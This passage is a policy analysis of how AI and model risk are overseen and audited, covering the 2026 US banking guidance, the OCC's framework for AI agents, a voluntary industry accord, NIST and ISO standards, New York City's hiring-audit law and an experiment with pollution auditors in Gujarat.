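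*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. It keeps effective challenge but drops the annual review, so the timing of reviews now depends on the model, how often it changes and what data are available. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validating it, if the bank considers limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

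Banks also risk less by ignoring the guidance. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for non-compliance alone, although they can still act if poor model management results in a violation of law or an unsafe practice. This flexibility has some merit, because an annual review of a simple, stable model may waste time that validators could spend on a model that changes every week. But a fixed date is hard to postpone quietly, and without one, a bank under pressure can find a reason to skip this year's review.

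The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaces a conventional credit-scoring model, which the guidance covers, with a language model that reads each application, the new model is out of scope, even though its answers vary more and its supplier can change it without notice. The agencies still expect banks to decide through their own risk management which controls such a system needs. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to sort out many of the difficult questions themselves.

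The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners had begun asking banks where they used AI in higher-risk work such as lending, how they oversaw suppliers, and whether they had "kill switches".

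On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate AI systems and autonomous agents in banking (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The title follows an executive order that told US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework has 16 components, including human approval for consequential decisions, records that allow someone to reconstruct what an agent did, and ways to suspend an agent or reverse its actions. Under the framework, a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary or when updates and new prompts change a system's behaviour, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

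The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks have a fair idea of what an examiner might ask, but no rule sets how often they must retest a language model.

### Outside audits of frontier developers

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, from 2028. How much these audits achieve will depend on what the auditors examine. In 2025, three server faults affected Anthropic's Claude models over about six weeks. An auditor who tested the models on one randomly chosen day that year would have had only about a 12% chance of testing during that period. Auditors would learn more by examining the company's incident records and checking that promised repairs, such as Anthropic's continuous quality tests, are in place.

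The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, also includes outside audits. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
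2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This arrangement lets the auditor bypass the managers responsible for a release, which OpenAI's uneasy testers had no way to do in 2025. However, the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, and the four commitments don't require a company to publish the results.

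The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor checks whether controls "are operating as intended". An auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had run its usual evaluations on the GPT-4o update would have found nothing wrong. The companies have agreed to meet to set standards, which could widen the audits. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

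### NIST and ISO frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibilities), map (describe the system and its risks), measure, and manage. A company can use it to find gaps in its reviews, but NIST doesn't inspect or certify anyone. NIST's AI 800-4 report, discussed earlier, describes how much remains unsettled about monitoring.

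ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), published by two international standards bodies, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers at planned intervals. An outside certifier checks that the organisation meets these requirements, usually in a three-year cycle with a visit each year. A related standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives advice on managing AI risks.

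A certificate shows that the company has a working process, not that a particular model is accurate. An insurer could hold one even if its system got a quarter of flood claims wrong, provided the insurer had assessed and recorded that risk and decided what to do about it. Customers should therefore ask for test results as well.

### Whether mandated audits find faults

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

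The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool passes 390 of 600 men (65%) and 200 of 400 women (50%). The ratio for women is

0.50 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.77.

US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Under the city's law, the employer must publish the 0.77 ratio but doesn't have to change the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a program that chose candidates at random would score well, with an average ratio of about 1.

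For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 may not have broken the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tools because a person makes the real decision. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, and an employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

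The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising because candidates who receive no notice may not know that software rejected them.

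Critics of mandatory review can point to this record. Employers paid for audits that measured one narrow thing, most employers published no audit, and there is no clear evidence that hiring became fairer. Larger schemes could have similar problems. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that sets its own thresholds and assesses itself could produce hundreds of pages without finding a fault that a few days of testing on real cases would reveal. Reviews also cost small organisations more in proportion to their size. The OCC had to clarify in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

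A legal duty to keep records and report failures gives investigators evidence even if a company's own review was poor. Without such a duty, the health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost was in wide use before Obermeyer and colleagues found its bias, which they could do only because they had one hospital's data. In contrast, US law required Waymo to file a recall report, which is largely why the public knows what caused its cars to pass stopped school buses. A legal duty also protects a careful company from losing business to a competitor that skips this work.

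The strongest evidence that an audit's design matters comes from outside AI. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors commonly reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. For a random half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, had them paid from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

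The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Repeating a pollution reading is also easier than repeating an assessment of an AI agent. But under New York's law and ISO/IEC 42001, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat used to. The accord also allows this arrangement. A regulator could test whether this arrangement matters for AI by having a second auditor repeat a few randomly chosen audits and comparing the results.
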